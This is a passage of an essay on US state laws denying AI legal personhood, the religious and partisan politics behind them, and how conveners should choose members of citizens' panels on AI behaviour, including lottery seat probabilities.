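Several sponsors have given openly religious reasons. Representative Cody Maynard argues in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) that rights come from the Creator, while machines come from people. Senator Mark Pody wanted Tennessee to distinguish artificial intelligence from "God-created life", according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Ohio's Thaddeus Claggett cites *imago Dei*, the doctrine that God made human beings in his image. He also told reporters that being able to speak would not make a donkey human, apparently referring to the talking donkey in the Book of Numbers.

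Other motives are secular. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) traces North Dakota's law to fears that digital systems would take over from human government. The sponsor of Kentucky's bill, Democrat Adrielle Camuel, wants to stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026). Some sponsors also mention child safety, which *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay on the bills, calls an especially weak reason. A child can become attached to a chatbot whether or not anyone can sue it.

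### The link to abortion

The existing divide most closely linked to AI's moral status is abortion, which the American parties took about two decades to turn into a partisan issue. Kalantry (2025) notes in *Legal Personhood of Potential People* that Idaho and Utah, which deny that AI can be a person, also have laws treating embryos as people. Idaho's abortion law covers every "individual organism of the species Homo sapiens from fertilization until live birth". Utah's homicide law includes an unborn child at any stage of development.

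Kalantry argues that legislators in both states use a genetic idea of the person, in which all genetic humans are legal persons and nothing else is. On this view, an embryo is a person and an AI system can never be one, however intelligent it becomes. She objects that this idea can't explain why corporations, which have no genes, are legal persons in both states. Both laws make an exception for them.

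Kalantry's evidence is strongest for the Utah sponsor, Representative Brooks, who told the legislature that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". He accepted in an interview with her that AI might come to seem human, but said basic principles suggested that it wasn't a person and that "pre-birth entities" were. Nichols, by contrast, wrote to her about the Creator, human dignity and confusion in the courts, and didn't mention genes. Someone who believes that God gave human beings a special place can support both kinds of law without any theory about DNA.

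A Tennessee bill provides a better test than either interview. It originally excluded AI and machines from the definition of a person and defined a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens*, including the unborn from fertilization onward. According to the summary in Legilist's *SB 837*, the Senate then replaced the whole text with a single statement that a "person" does not include AI or machines. The House passed that version 93 to 2.

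The sponsor connected AI with the unborn, as Kalantry's account would predict. But once the Senate had cut the part about the unborn, a large majority could support the remaining sentence about software, including Democrats who would have fought a definition of human life.

Kalantry and Claggett want the same law for now, although they disagree about what a person is. Kalantry criticizes the reasoning in Idaho and Utah but agrees that AI should not be a legal person. She relies on legal scholar Jessica Berg's theory that a nonhuman can become a legal person if it has morally relevant interests of its own, or if its personhood would benefit people. Kalantry thinks today's AI has no such interests, and that making it a legal person would mainly help companies avoid paying for harm. She would reconsider if AI became conscious, whereas Claggett says AI will never be sentient.

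### What religions teach

Many religious organizations have a position on whether AI is a person. The Vatican's 2025 note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, says people should never misrepresent AI as a person. In 2019, the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention published a statement by evangelical leaders that said no one should assign human worth, dignity or moral agency to technology.

Jewish scholars took up a similar question long before computers. Around 1700 Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi asked whether a golem, an artificial man of Jewish legend, could count toward the ten men needed for communal prayer, and decided that it couldn't. He pointed to a story in the Talmud in which one sage makes such a man and another returns it to dust. Destroying it would have been murder if it had counted as a person.

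Buddhism extends moral concern to all sentient beings and doesn't hold that only humans have minds. In conversations with scientists published in 1992, the Dalai Lama did not rule out that a stream of consciousness might one day enter a computer. A Buddhist temple in Japan has held funerals for Sony's robot dogs, though a funeral can comfort the owners even if the priest doesn't believe the dogs have minds.

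These traditions can still agree on a good deal of policy. In 2023, Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which began at the Vatican, and leaders of several Asian religions signed it in Hiroshima in 2024. They endorsed principles such as transparency, responsibility and privacy, none of which depends on whether a machine could have a mind.

The doctrine that humans are made in God's image also settles less than the American sponsors suggest. It explains why humans have a special dignity, but not how to treat everything else. Catholics don't think animals bear God's image, yet their catechism condemns making animals suffer needlessly. A bishop would probably say that AI can't suffer, but if he were wrong, the doctrine alone wouldn't imply that its suffering didn't matter.

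Churches therefore have a nearly settled position on personhood. They have members, officers and old teachings to draw on, so a convener could reasonably ask them for that position. She would learn less by asking churches what their members, some of whom talk to a chatbot every night, think a company owes a chatbot that generates pleas not to be deleted.

### What a vote of 94 to 2 can show

Oklahoma's House passed its ban by 94 votes to 2 on March 23, 2026, according to PRIA's *Oklahoma HB 3546*. Republicans held about 80 of the 101 seats, so at least a dozen Democrats must have voted for it, and one of the nine sponsors was a Democrat. If the issue had followed the religious and partisan divide over abortion, the vote should have been much closer to the parties' shares of the seats.

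Tennessee's votes are harder to interpret. PRIA's *Tennessee SB 0837* lists totals of 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, two days apart. The Senate had 27 Republicans and 6 Democrats, so the six votes against may well have come from the six Democrats, although the totals can't prove it. Republicans held 75 of the 99 House seats, so at least 18 Democrats must have voted yes. The Senate may therefore have divided along party lines over a sentence that the House passed almost unanimously.

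A lopsided vote can mean that people have thought about a question and agree, as Americans do about selling children chatbots that simulate sex. It can also mean that nobody has yet given legislators a reason to vote no, which seems closer to what happened in these votes. AI systems have no rights to lose, so a yes vote harms nobody today. Voting no could seriously hurt a legislator politically, since an opponent could accuse her of wanting to give rights to robots.

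*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found virtually no organized opposition to the bills and little input from experts on consciousness. The main legal challenge, which was pending in the spring of 2026, comes from the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal advocacy group best known for representing chimpanzees and elephants. The group argues that Utah's legislature has intruded on the courts' powers, and any benefit to AI would be a side effect.

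Even the people who oppose such measures mostly don't defend AI. In Minnesota, a bipartisan group of legislators proposed a constitutional amendment to deny AI the right to free speech. Senator Erin Maye Quade, a sponsor, argued that AI programs are platforms built by people. A lawyer for the free-speech group FIRE objected that AI is a tool and that its users have rights, according to *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026). The two disagreed about the amendment, but neither thought that AI was a speaker.

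The Confederate flag patent is a useful precedent. Its routine renewals would have made the question look settled in 1992, but a year later one senator objected and the agreement fell apart. Vote counts can't show whether agreement on the AI bans will fall apart in the same way or last because almost everyone really does support them.

One way to find out is to replace the word "person" with specific cases in which people have something to lose. Suppose a trucking company wants its AI dispatcher to hold money in its own name to compensate people hurt in accidents. Some business owners might welcome this, while injured drivers might prefer to sue the company. Or suppose a company plans to delete an AI companion that a widow has talked to for five years, and the companion says it is afraid. A legislator who voted for Oklahoma's ban could take either side, because a ban on personhood doesn't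 settle what the company may do.

Such cases could also produce unusual alliances. An animal advocate may favor protecting the chatbot because she thinks suffering matters wherever it occurs, or she may resent the attention it takes from animals. A conservative Baptist who relies on an AI companion may want the company to keep it running. His pastor may disagree, and so may an atheist union organizer who thinks talk of suffering software distracts from workers who lost their jobs to AI.

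Opponents of AI personhood already make both religious and secular arguments. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, bases rights on the created nature of human beings. He warns that AI personhood would protect companies from lawsuits, give AI developers more political power and make relationships with AI more acceptable. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, make a secular argument that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious. Even if they were, Hoel and Aguirre think, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because advanced systems work as swarms and not as individuals. A panel that included only Ehrett's side could miss this scientific argument against personhood.

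### The prediction of a new divide

In *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society*, Caviola argues that the present quiet will give way to confusion and deep disagreement over whether AI systems are conscious and what rights they deserve. Hohmann's *Sentient AI* reports that the philosopher Jonathan Birch similarly worries that people could split into two camps, one that perceives AI as sentient and one that perceives it as unfeeling. Each camp might think the other was making a terrible mistake, either by treating AI cruelly or by imagining feelings it doesn't have.

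Some premises of Caviola's argument have much better evidence than others. He expects AI systems to seem increasingly human and many people to form strong bonds with them. This is already happening on a modest scale, and in 2024, 17% of Americans thought sentient AI existed. But people may treat AI kindly without thinking it conscious. PRISM's *Lucius Caviola*, an introduction to his work, mentions experiments in which people refused to harm an AI in economic games even though they said it wasn't conscious.

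He also expects that no evidence will settle the question, because consciousness is hard to define and measure. A system's humanlike behavior may also be poor evidence of how it works inside. Scientists disagree about whether a computer could be conscious or whether consciousness needs a living body. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's book *AI and Consciousness* opens with a section whose heading begins "Experts Do Not Know and You Do Not Know". The premise that evidence won't settle the question is probably the strongest. Nuclear power was different in this respect, because people could at least agree on what counted as a meltdown.

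People also have different incentives in this debate. Companies would lose money if they had to look after their AI systems, and far more if the systems owned themselves. People worried about safety may fear that AI with rights would take power from humans. The other side includes people who love their AI companions, people with ethical concerns, and possibly the systems themselves, if they ask for protection.

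These incentives seem real, but they may not produce two clear camps. Caviola pointed out in an earlier essay that people dote on their pets and ignore factory farms. Similarly, users might insist that their own AI companions be happy but never think about the millions of AI systems that sort invoices in a data center. Activists who care about those systems could be as isolated as animal advocates are today.

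Caviola's remaining premise is that the stakes will turn disagreement into organized conflict. He compares AI rights with slavery, abortion, women's rights and animal rights, but these disputes led to very different levels of conflict. Abortion has polarized Americans for decades without leading to anything like a civil war, and the animal rights movement has stayed fairly small. Early attempts to advocate for AI failed, including a group called People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners, named after a common way of training AI. Caviola thinks these efforts came too early. He may be right, but the same explanation could be given for a movement that will never grow.

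Deep disagreement about AI consciousness is also not yet a social cleavage. People who believe their chatbot is conscious have no obvious social base, little shared identity and hardly any organizations. Those who say it isn't have churches and state legislators on their side, but few think of themselves as part of a camp. The disagreement would become a cleavage only if believers in AI consciousness came to live differently from everyone else, found one another and built lasting organizations. Families that include an AI at dinner might be the start of that, but the belief could equally remain private, like belief in ghosts.

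Caviola raises the possibility that Democrats will come to support AI rights and Republicans will come to oppose them. Martínez and Winter found a small gap in that direction. But a Democrat is proposing Kentucky's ban, and many Democrats dislike the companies that would benefit if an AI could be blamed for its own mistakes. The parties' leaders could still choose opposite sides later, as they did on abortion, which would give their voters a cue to follow.

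Birch has proposed a centrist position on AI consciousness that takes seriously both the risk of seeing minds where there are none and the need to find out whether AI could be conscious. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a reply by another writer on digital minds, observes that political frames for the subject haven't yet taken hold and that early ones may shape those that do. It raises the concern that calling one position the center implies that one side doesn't care about error and the other doesn't care about finding out. People might then divide into those two camps, which didn't exist before the label.

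### Agreement on policy without agreement on minds

Even if people never agree about AI consciousness, they may still agree on what to do. In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, Bales and Gabriel (2026) argue that continuing public deliberation could find or build an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Where that fails, deliberation might produce compromises. Bales and Gabriel want to avoid open conflict, but they also don't want people to stop raising the question.

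Some policies already look acceptable to people who disagree about whether AI has moral status. A rule against chatbots that plead with users not to leave would please both people who think the distress might be real and people who think it is a sales trick. In 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models have a welfare to protect. Users who find that idea absurd lose very little. A ban on developing sentient AI, which two-thirds of Americans with an opinion support, may be another such policy, since people can support it out of compassion, fear or faith.

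But an overlap can disappear once circumstances change. If a company built a sentient system despite the ban, people who supported the ban out of compassion would want to protect the system, and those who supported it out of fear might want to destroy it. A compromise also requires a middle option that both sides can accept. The company could store a copy of the widow's companion without running it, which would cost little and allow it to be restored later. She might see this as a reprieve, while her pastor might see it as a harmless way to humor her. But if she thinks her companion is awake and lonely, she may see storage as imprisonment.

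Bales and Gabriel admit that deliberation can be slow and hard to sustain, and they think it depends on mutual respect and hope that it can succeed. The new laws could make deliberation harder. The Regulatory Review notes that none of them expires or requires legislators to review it as the science develops. It suggests making such bans lapse after ten years unless renewed, or requiring a review if the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the evidence had changed. An opponent of AI personhood could accept either proposal without giving up the ban, and a ten-year limit would give people who now have no answer a deadline for reaching one.

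## When group presence on an AI panel matters most

A state that reviewed its ban on AI personhood after ten years would probably want advice from a panel, and someone would have to decide who sat on it. One argument says the convener should seat members of the affected groups on almost any panel about how AI behaves:

1. Having members of a group present adds most where the group's interests are unsettled.
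2. People's interests in how AI behaves are unsettled.
3. So group presence matters most on AI panels.

The argument works only if "unsettled" means the same thing in both premises, either that parties ignore an issue or that people don't yet know what they want.

### Does presence add most where interests are unsettled?

Mansbridge's case for the first premise originally relied on a few examples, such as the Confederate flag patent, but by 2023 she had better evidence. In her restatement, she writes that she has become far more hopeful about some quotas outside the United States, partly because of political scientist Ana Catalano Weeks's work on laws that require parties to run a minimum share of women. Weeks found that these laws have their greatest effect on right-wing parties and on relatively unsettled issues such as parental leave. Party leaders might otherwise avoid those issues because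 they cut across party lines and could split a party's supporters.

*Making Gender Salient*, Clayton's (2023) review of Weeks's book, describes how Weeks tested the effects of quota laws. She compared trends in rich democracies that adopted these laws with trends in those that didn't. She then paired Belgium with Austria and Portugal with Italy, matching each country that had a quota law with a similar one that did not. Quotas were associated with about 19 more weeks of paid parental leave and leave for fathers. Weeks reports in *How Gender Quotas Broaden the Political Agenda* that they did not raise total spending on families. A Belgian Christian Democrat told her that childcare received little attention when only a few women sat on the relevant committee, but later became one of the biggest items in the budget.

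Her explanation is that parties already have firm positions on taxes and wages, so a new conservative woman in parliament votes with her party on those issues. On parental leave, the new member may agree with women in opposing parties, and her own party has no firm position for her to follow.

There are two reasons for caution. In one of Weeks's analyses, parties wrote more about equality after a quota law even though the share of women in parliament hadn't risen. Clayton suggests that countries may pass quota laws when they are already becoming more interested in equality, in which case the laws would explain less of the change. The women in these countries also had power that members of an AI panel usually don't get. In Belgium they became ministers for employment and social affairs, and in Portugal they worked through parliamentary committees.

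A bigger problem for the premise is that women's views on mothers' employment were fairly settled. Women in these countries support it more than men do and give it higher priority, according to the University of Bath's *New book from Dr Ana Catalano Weeks focuses on policy impact*, and the gap appears within parties of the left and the right. Many women therefore had a clear position even though the parties did not. Weeks's finding supports seating members of a group that roughly knows what it wants but can't get heard. It isn't evidence about people who are still undecided, such as the widower who doesn't yet know whether he wants a chatbot to say "I love you".

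There is less evidence for his case. Mansbridge argues that good negotiators look for the interests behind people's stated positions, including some that the representatives may never have put into words. Someone who shares the group's experience can find those interests by consulting her own reactions, perhaps without noticing. Mansbridge cites research by Barry Burden suggesting that a legislator who smokes may be more opposed to cigarette taxes without thinking of himself as the smokers' representative.

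The same can happen when a group already has a settled position. A union may demand a ban on software that times breaks, while a warehouse worker on the panel realizes she would welcome a log of her breaks that only she could open.

So the first premise is plausible if it means that presence adds a good deal where interests are unsettled. Nobody has shown that it adds the most there. Distrust, the other context that Mansbridge singles out in 2023, may matter as much.

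### Are interests in AI behavior unsettled?

Some groups already have positions on particular AI questions. Unions know what they want on automated firing, legislators of both parties have nearly agreed that chatbots shouldn't simulate sex with minors, and many churches have a position on AI personhood. But adults who rely on a companion chatbot have no common view of what it should say to them.

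The second premise therefore holds for only some questions about AI, so the general conclusion fails. For each question, a convener would do better to ask whether each group already knows what it wants, whether its members would say so to outsiders, and whether an organization they trust already speaks for them.

| The group's interests | A question about AI | What members add | Whom to seat |
|---|---|---|---|
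| Unsettled | May a companion chatbot tell a housebound adult that it loves her? | They notice what is at stake | Several users who disagree, and people who care for users |
| Settled, but members distrust outsiders | May a public clinic's chatbot pass migrants' addresses to immigration officers? | They hear what patients won't tell officials | Migrants, or someone they trust to report for them |
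| Settled, and a trusted organization exists | May software fire a warehouse worker without a manager's review? | Less, though they may correct details | A union official, perhaps with one worker |
| Settled, and nearly everyone agrees | May a chatbot simulate sex with a child? | Little on the main question | People who know how to enforce the rule |

In the clinic case, the panel needs a migrant because patients may tell only her that they already give false addresses or have stopped bringing their children in. Anyone can guess, without her help, that migrants would object. Her presence may still not make patients trust the clinic. Mansbridge accepts evidence from Katherine Tate that Black Americans feel better represented by Black politicians but don't become more trusting of the political system as a whole.

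In the warehouse case, a union official may represent the workers better than a worker picked at random, because the official has negotiated over such rules before and answers to the union's members, while a panelist answers to nobody. People can also be less watchful of a representative who resembles them. One Black member of Congress told Carol Swain that Black voters' loyalty to their incumbents meant there was no "vigilance about your performance", a remark Mansbridge quotes as a warning about descriptive representation. A left-wing politician would be a weaker choice than the official, since legislatures now have few members from working-class backgrounds.

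A question can move from one row to another over time. Mansbridge describes childcare, sexual harassment, racial bias in policing and Black maternal health as previously unsettled issues that candidates began to campaign on as more women and Black politicians won office. If companion users formed an association with elected leaders and a program, a convener could eventually rely on it much as she relies on the union.

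### How real panels choose their members

Existing AI panels mostly select people by census traits or professional expertise.

| Panel | Size | Basis of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | Lottery balanced by canton, sex, age, education and political self-placement |
| Citizens' assembly in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, 2026 | 80 | Lottery balanced by age, gender, origin, education and size of community |
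| OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec, 2025 | About 1,000 | Spread of age, gender, race, education and AI use, among people who read English |
| OpenAI's well-being council, 2025 | A small group of experts | Expertise in mental health, child development and how people use technology |

The Swiss assembly is the best documented. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing to give up four days. The volunteers were more likely than respondents overall to have a university-level education (49% versus 44%) and less likely to place themselves on the right (7% versus 11%).

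To correct for this, the organizers gave each volunteer a different chance of selection to bring the final group close to their targets. It partly worked. Of the 40 members, 37.5% had a university-level education and 8% placed themselves on the right. The questionnaire had also asked which AI tools people used and how they felt about AI, but the organizers didn't use those answers in the draw. Members compared their uses of AI in small groups on the first day, after the draw.

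In their final message, the members urged everyone to "keep human friends" and to avoid humanizing AI. This may be excellent advice, but the organizers hadn't selected for people who talk to a chatbot every night, so readers can't tell whether any member knew what such people would give up by following it. The panel also met in person for four full days, which would have excluded anyone who can't leave home.

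The German assembly, which met in person and online, considered how technology could help people live independently in old age, including when they need care. *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI* explains that the state parliament also wanted the selection to take account of living situations, such as those of shift workers and single parents. One member, Eva Dalyan, looks after nursing home residents and people with dementia. She first thought her invitation was a joke, because she hadn't been to university and had nothing to do with politics. Her work made her well suited to the panel, but she got her seat by luck, because giving or needing care was not one of the listed criteria.

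OpenAI's survey came closer to selecting for experience, because it sought participants with different levels of AI use. Participants agreed with a model's reading of the company's rules about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. But participants ranked answers alone and never had to weigh one principle against another. OpenAI gives the example of people judging erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance.

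OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) lists psychologists, a pediatrician and researchers who study technology and mental health. It says OpenAI looked for more experts in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. Experience of using a chatbot for companionship was not a criterion for choosing members.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the council unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026. Its members feared emotional dependency and thought minors would get around the controls. They had a strong case on minors, because the company's age detection had at times mistaken about 12% of them for adults.

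The plan also concerned adults, whose interests are much less settled. A user might have told the council that erotica was harmless fun, or that it had ended her marriage. Either account could have changed the advice, though perhaps not the outcome, because the company had already told the council that it meant to go ahead. Members of an affected group can improve a panel's advice, but they can't make a company follow it. In March the company postponed the launch indefinitely, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

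### What a lottery of 40 seats can miss

Choosing panel members by lottery is fair to small groups over many panels. Mansbridge calls a body chosen this way "microcosmic", because it is meant to be a small copy of the public. "Selective" representation gives particular groups more seats than they would otherwise get. She thought it necessary only when something in the system keeps a group below its natural share. On a small panel, chance alone can keep a group below that share.

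Suppose 4% of the public talk to a companion chatbot every day, and a convener fills 40 seats by lottery. Each seat has a 96% chance of going to someone else, so the chance that the panel has no daily user is 0.96⁴⁰, or about 20%. The chance of exactly one is 40 × 0.04 × 0.96³⁹, or about 33%, which leaves a 48% chance of two or more.

The same calculation works for panels of other sizes. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* describes a county assembly on AI in Washington State that had 29 members. The German assembly had 80.

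| Seats filled by lottery | No member of the group | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 31% | 37% | 32% |
| 40 | 20% | 33% | 48% |
| 80 | 4% | 13% | 83% |

An organizer who wanted a 95% chance of at least two daily users would need 117 seats. These figures also assume that daily users accept invitations as readily as everyone else. If they volunteered half as often, perhaps because they were embarrassed or lived alone and found travel hard, the chance that a 40-seat panel would have no daily users would rise from 20% to about 44%. The Swiss method of weighting volunteers could correct this, but only if the organizers included chatbot use in the criteria.

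Reserving two seats for daily users removes the risk of having none or only one, but it also overrepresents them on average, by an amount that depends on the method. If the convener reserves two seats and fills the other 38 from the whole public, the panel will have 3.5 daily users on average, or about 9% of the seats, compared with 4% of the public. If she runs the lottery first and adds daily users only when it produces fewer than two, the average is 2.3, or about 6%.

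The extra weight matters little while the panel deliberates, since two people can raise a problem without outvoting anyone. It matters more if the panel settles close questions by vote, as the Swiss assembly did when members disagreed over which proposals to keep. A convener could let the added members speak on everything but not vote, although they might reasonably resent it.

Two members are also too few to show how a group divides. If daily users are evenly split over whether a chatbot should profess love, two chosen at random will agree half the time, and the other 38 panelists may then mistake their shared view for that of daily users in general. With four members, the chance that all agree falls to one in eight.

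A convener can't reserve seats for every group. If five separate groups each make up 4% of the public, a panel of 40 chosen by lottery will miss at least one of them about two times in three. Reserving two seats for each would take up a quarter of the panel.

CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026) reports on a proposal that the European Union build intersectionality, or attention to how traits such as race and sex combine, into its assemblies. The aim is reasonable, since Black women may have concerns that neither Black men nor white women share. But crossing just two sexes with the four age groups and seven cantons of the Swiss assembly would give 56 combinations for 40 seats. The convener can't reserve a seat for every combination, so she should reserve seats for the groups whose members would add most and fill the rest by lottery.

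### Which trait matters?

On a new question, a panel's organizer may not know which groups to reserve seats for. Age and sex are easy to count, but the important difference may be whether people use AI heavily, or whether a model has ever refused to help them. A panel could therefore match the census and still be made up mostly of AI enthusiasts. OpenAI found a hint of this problem when it funded experiments in public input. Its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* says some teams reported that people they had recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to support models' behavior in general.

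The convener can reduce this problem with the kind of questionnaire the Swiss organizers sent out. She could ask what people use AI for, whether it has refused them something important, whether they have stopped using it, and whether someone they live with depends on it. She could then choose people whose answers differ, including some who have never used a chatbot.

She will still overlook people, so she should leave a few seats empty and let the first members suggest who should fill them. Mansbridge describes a similar method for researchers who want to know which shared experiences matter. They observe, form a theory, observe again and revise the theory. A nurse on the panel might mention that a model wouldn't tell her what dose of a painkiller is fatal, and the convener could then look for a patient whom the same kind of refusal had protected.

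### Knowing in advance that interests are unsettled

The table of cases also seems to require knowledge that the convener doesn't have. She is supposed to seat members of a group when its interests are unsettled, but she may not learn this until members disagree in front of her.

A panel's organizer can learn a lot before choosing members by interviewing ten people from the group separately. If they all give the same answer for the same reasons, the group's interests are probably settled. If they contradict one another or change their minds during the interview, the organizer should seat several members of the group.

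If the interviews leave her unsure, she can compare the two possible mistakes. She could seat two users who turn out to have nothing to add, in place of two people who might have been more useful. Or she could leave out users who would have noticed a serious problem. The second mistake is usually worse, and it is much harder to discover because the other panelists may never learn that they missed the problem.

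But the same reasoning applies to every group that might have something to add, and the panel doesn't have enough seats for them all, so she has to rank the groups by how much they stand to lose. On a rule about affectionate chatbots, the housebound woman would rank high because the rule could take away most of her evening conversation, while someone who tried a companion app once as a joke would rank low.

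### Creating the division it assumes

The political theorist Lisa Disch argues in *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox* (2012) that representatives help create the interests they claim only to stand for. In her 2021 book, *Making Constituencies*, she argues that representatives of all kinds create political divisions to win followers, and that these divisions are not inherent in society. If she is right, a convener who measures a partisan divide over chatbots by reserving ten seats for Democrats and ten for Republicans also tells those 20 people to act as partisans on a question where they might have found other reasons to agree or disagree.

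The same could happen with faith. In March 2026 Anthropic met Christian leaders at what it presented as the first of several gatherings with different religious and philosophical traditions (Beliefnet, 2026). Attendees quoted in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* said the purpose was to help refine the constitution, the written principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a ‘Child of God’?* reports that some of the Christians at first wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies. Brian Green, a Catholic ethicist who attended, thought Anthropic's staff were sincere and wanted to learn.

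Even a sincere company could have the effect Disch describes. If it asked each tradition in turn how a chatbot should treat a lonely user, Christians who had never discussed the matter would have to produce a Christian answer, and later groups might define their own answers against it. A Baptist church could then have a position on companion chatbots even though its members disagree about them.

But a convener can't avoid the problem by refusing to seat groups, because parties and churches would still organize people, and users without an association would still be unheard. Representatives also can't create whatever divisions they like, as the Pirate parties found when most of their voters left.

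The objection is therefore much stronger against seats for parties and faiths than against seats for people with a particular experience. A convener can still balance a panel by political views, as the Swiss organizers did. The panel members had placed themselves on a left-right scale in a questionnaire, but none sat as a delegate of the right. A churchgoer could likewise join a panel because she cares for a husband with dementia, and bring up her faith only if she thinks it matters.

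Seats for "companion users" might also create a group that didn't exist before. This could help users work out their ideas together before facing everyone else. But the first two or three users on a panel might define what "users" want for all the others. Choosing users who disagree with one another makes that less likely.

### Panels that arrive too late

In January 2025, North Rhine-Westphalia's parliament resolved to hold its assembly, and it approved the topic that December. The members first met in April 2026 and finished in June, almost 17 months after the resolution. Political positions on some AI questions shift faster than that. California's Republican senators came to support regulating companion chatbots within about a year, and a wide partisan gap over Anthropic's military restrictions appeared within two weeks.

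Companies can act even faster. In August 2026 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that is not allowed to suggest it has personal feelings for the user (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). A panel that had started work in the spring on whether chatbots should do this could have found that OpenAI had already built its own answer into the product.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore would deal with this by giving citizens control of the pace of AI development. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments. If the assembly could slow development, other panels would have more time. But it would be harder to convene than any panel so far, and governments and companies would have to agree to obey it.

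A more modest solution is to keep a standing pool of several hundred people who have already answered the questionnaire. When a question comes up, the convener could draw a panel from the pool within weeks and add people with the relevant experience. She could also skip questions that a legislature is about to decide and focus on ones that nobody is hurrying to answer, such as what a chatbot may say to a lonely adult.

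A company's decision also doesn't show what the people affected want. Teenagers didn't choose the rule about feelings, and OpenAI could reverse it as easily as it postponed erotica for adults. A panel that included teenagers could find out whether the rule protects them or just makes the chatbot less pleasant to talk to.

Permanent seats for fixed groups would soon be out of date because questions settle at different speeds. Mansbridge called permanent quotas relatively undesirable for a similar reason, and preferred arrangements that are easy to change, along with practical help such as day care and training for candidates. For an AI panel, that help might be pay, a video link for people who can't travel, and a promise not to publish members' names. Reserved seats could last for one question at a time, and a convener could stop reserving them for companion users once those users had an organization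 they trusted to speak for them.
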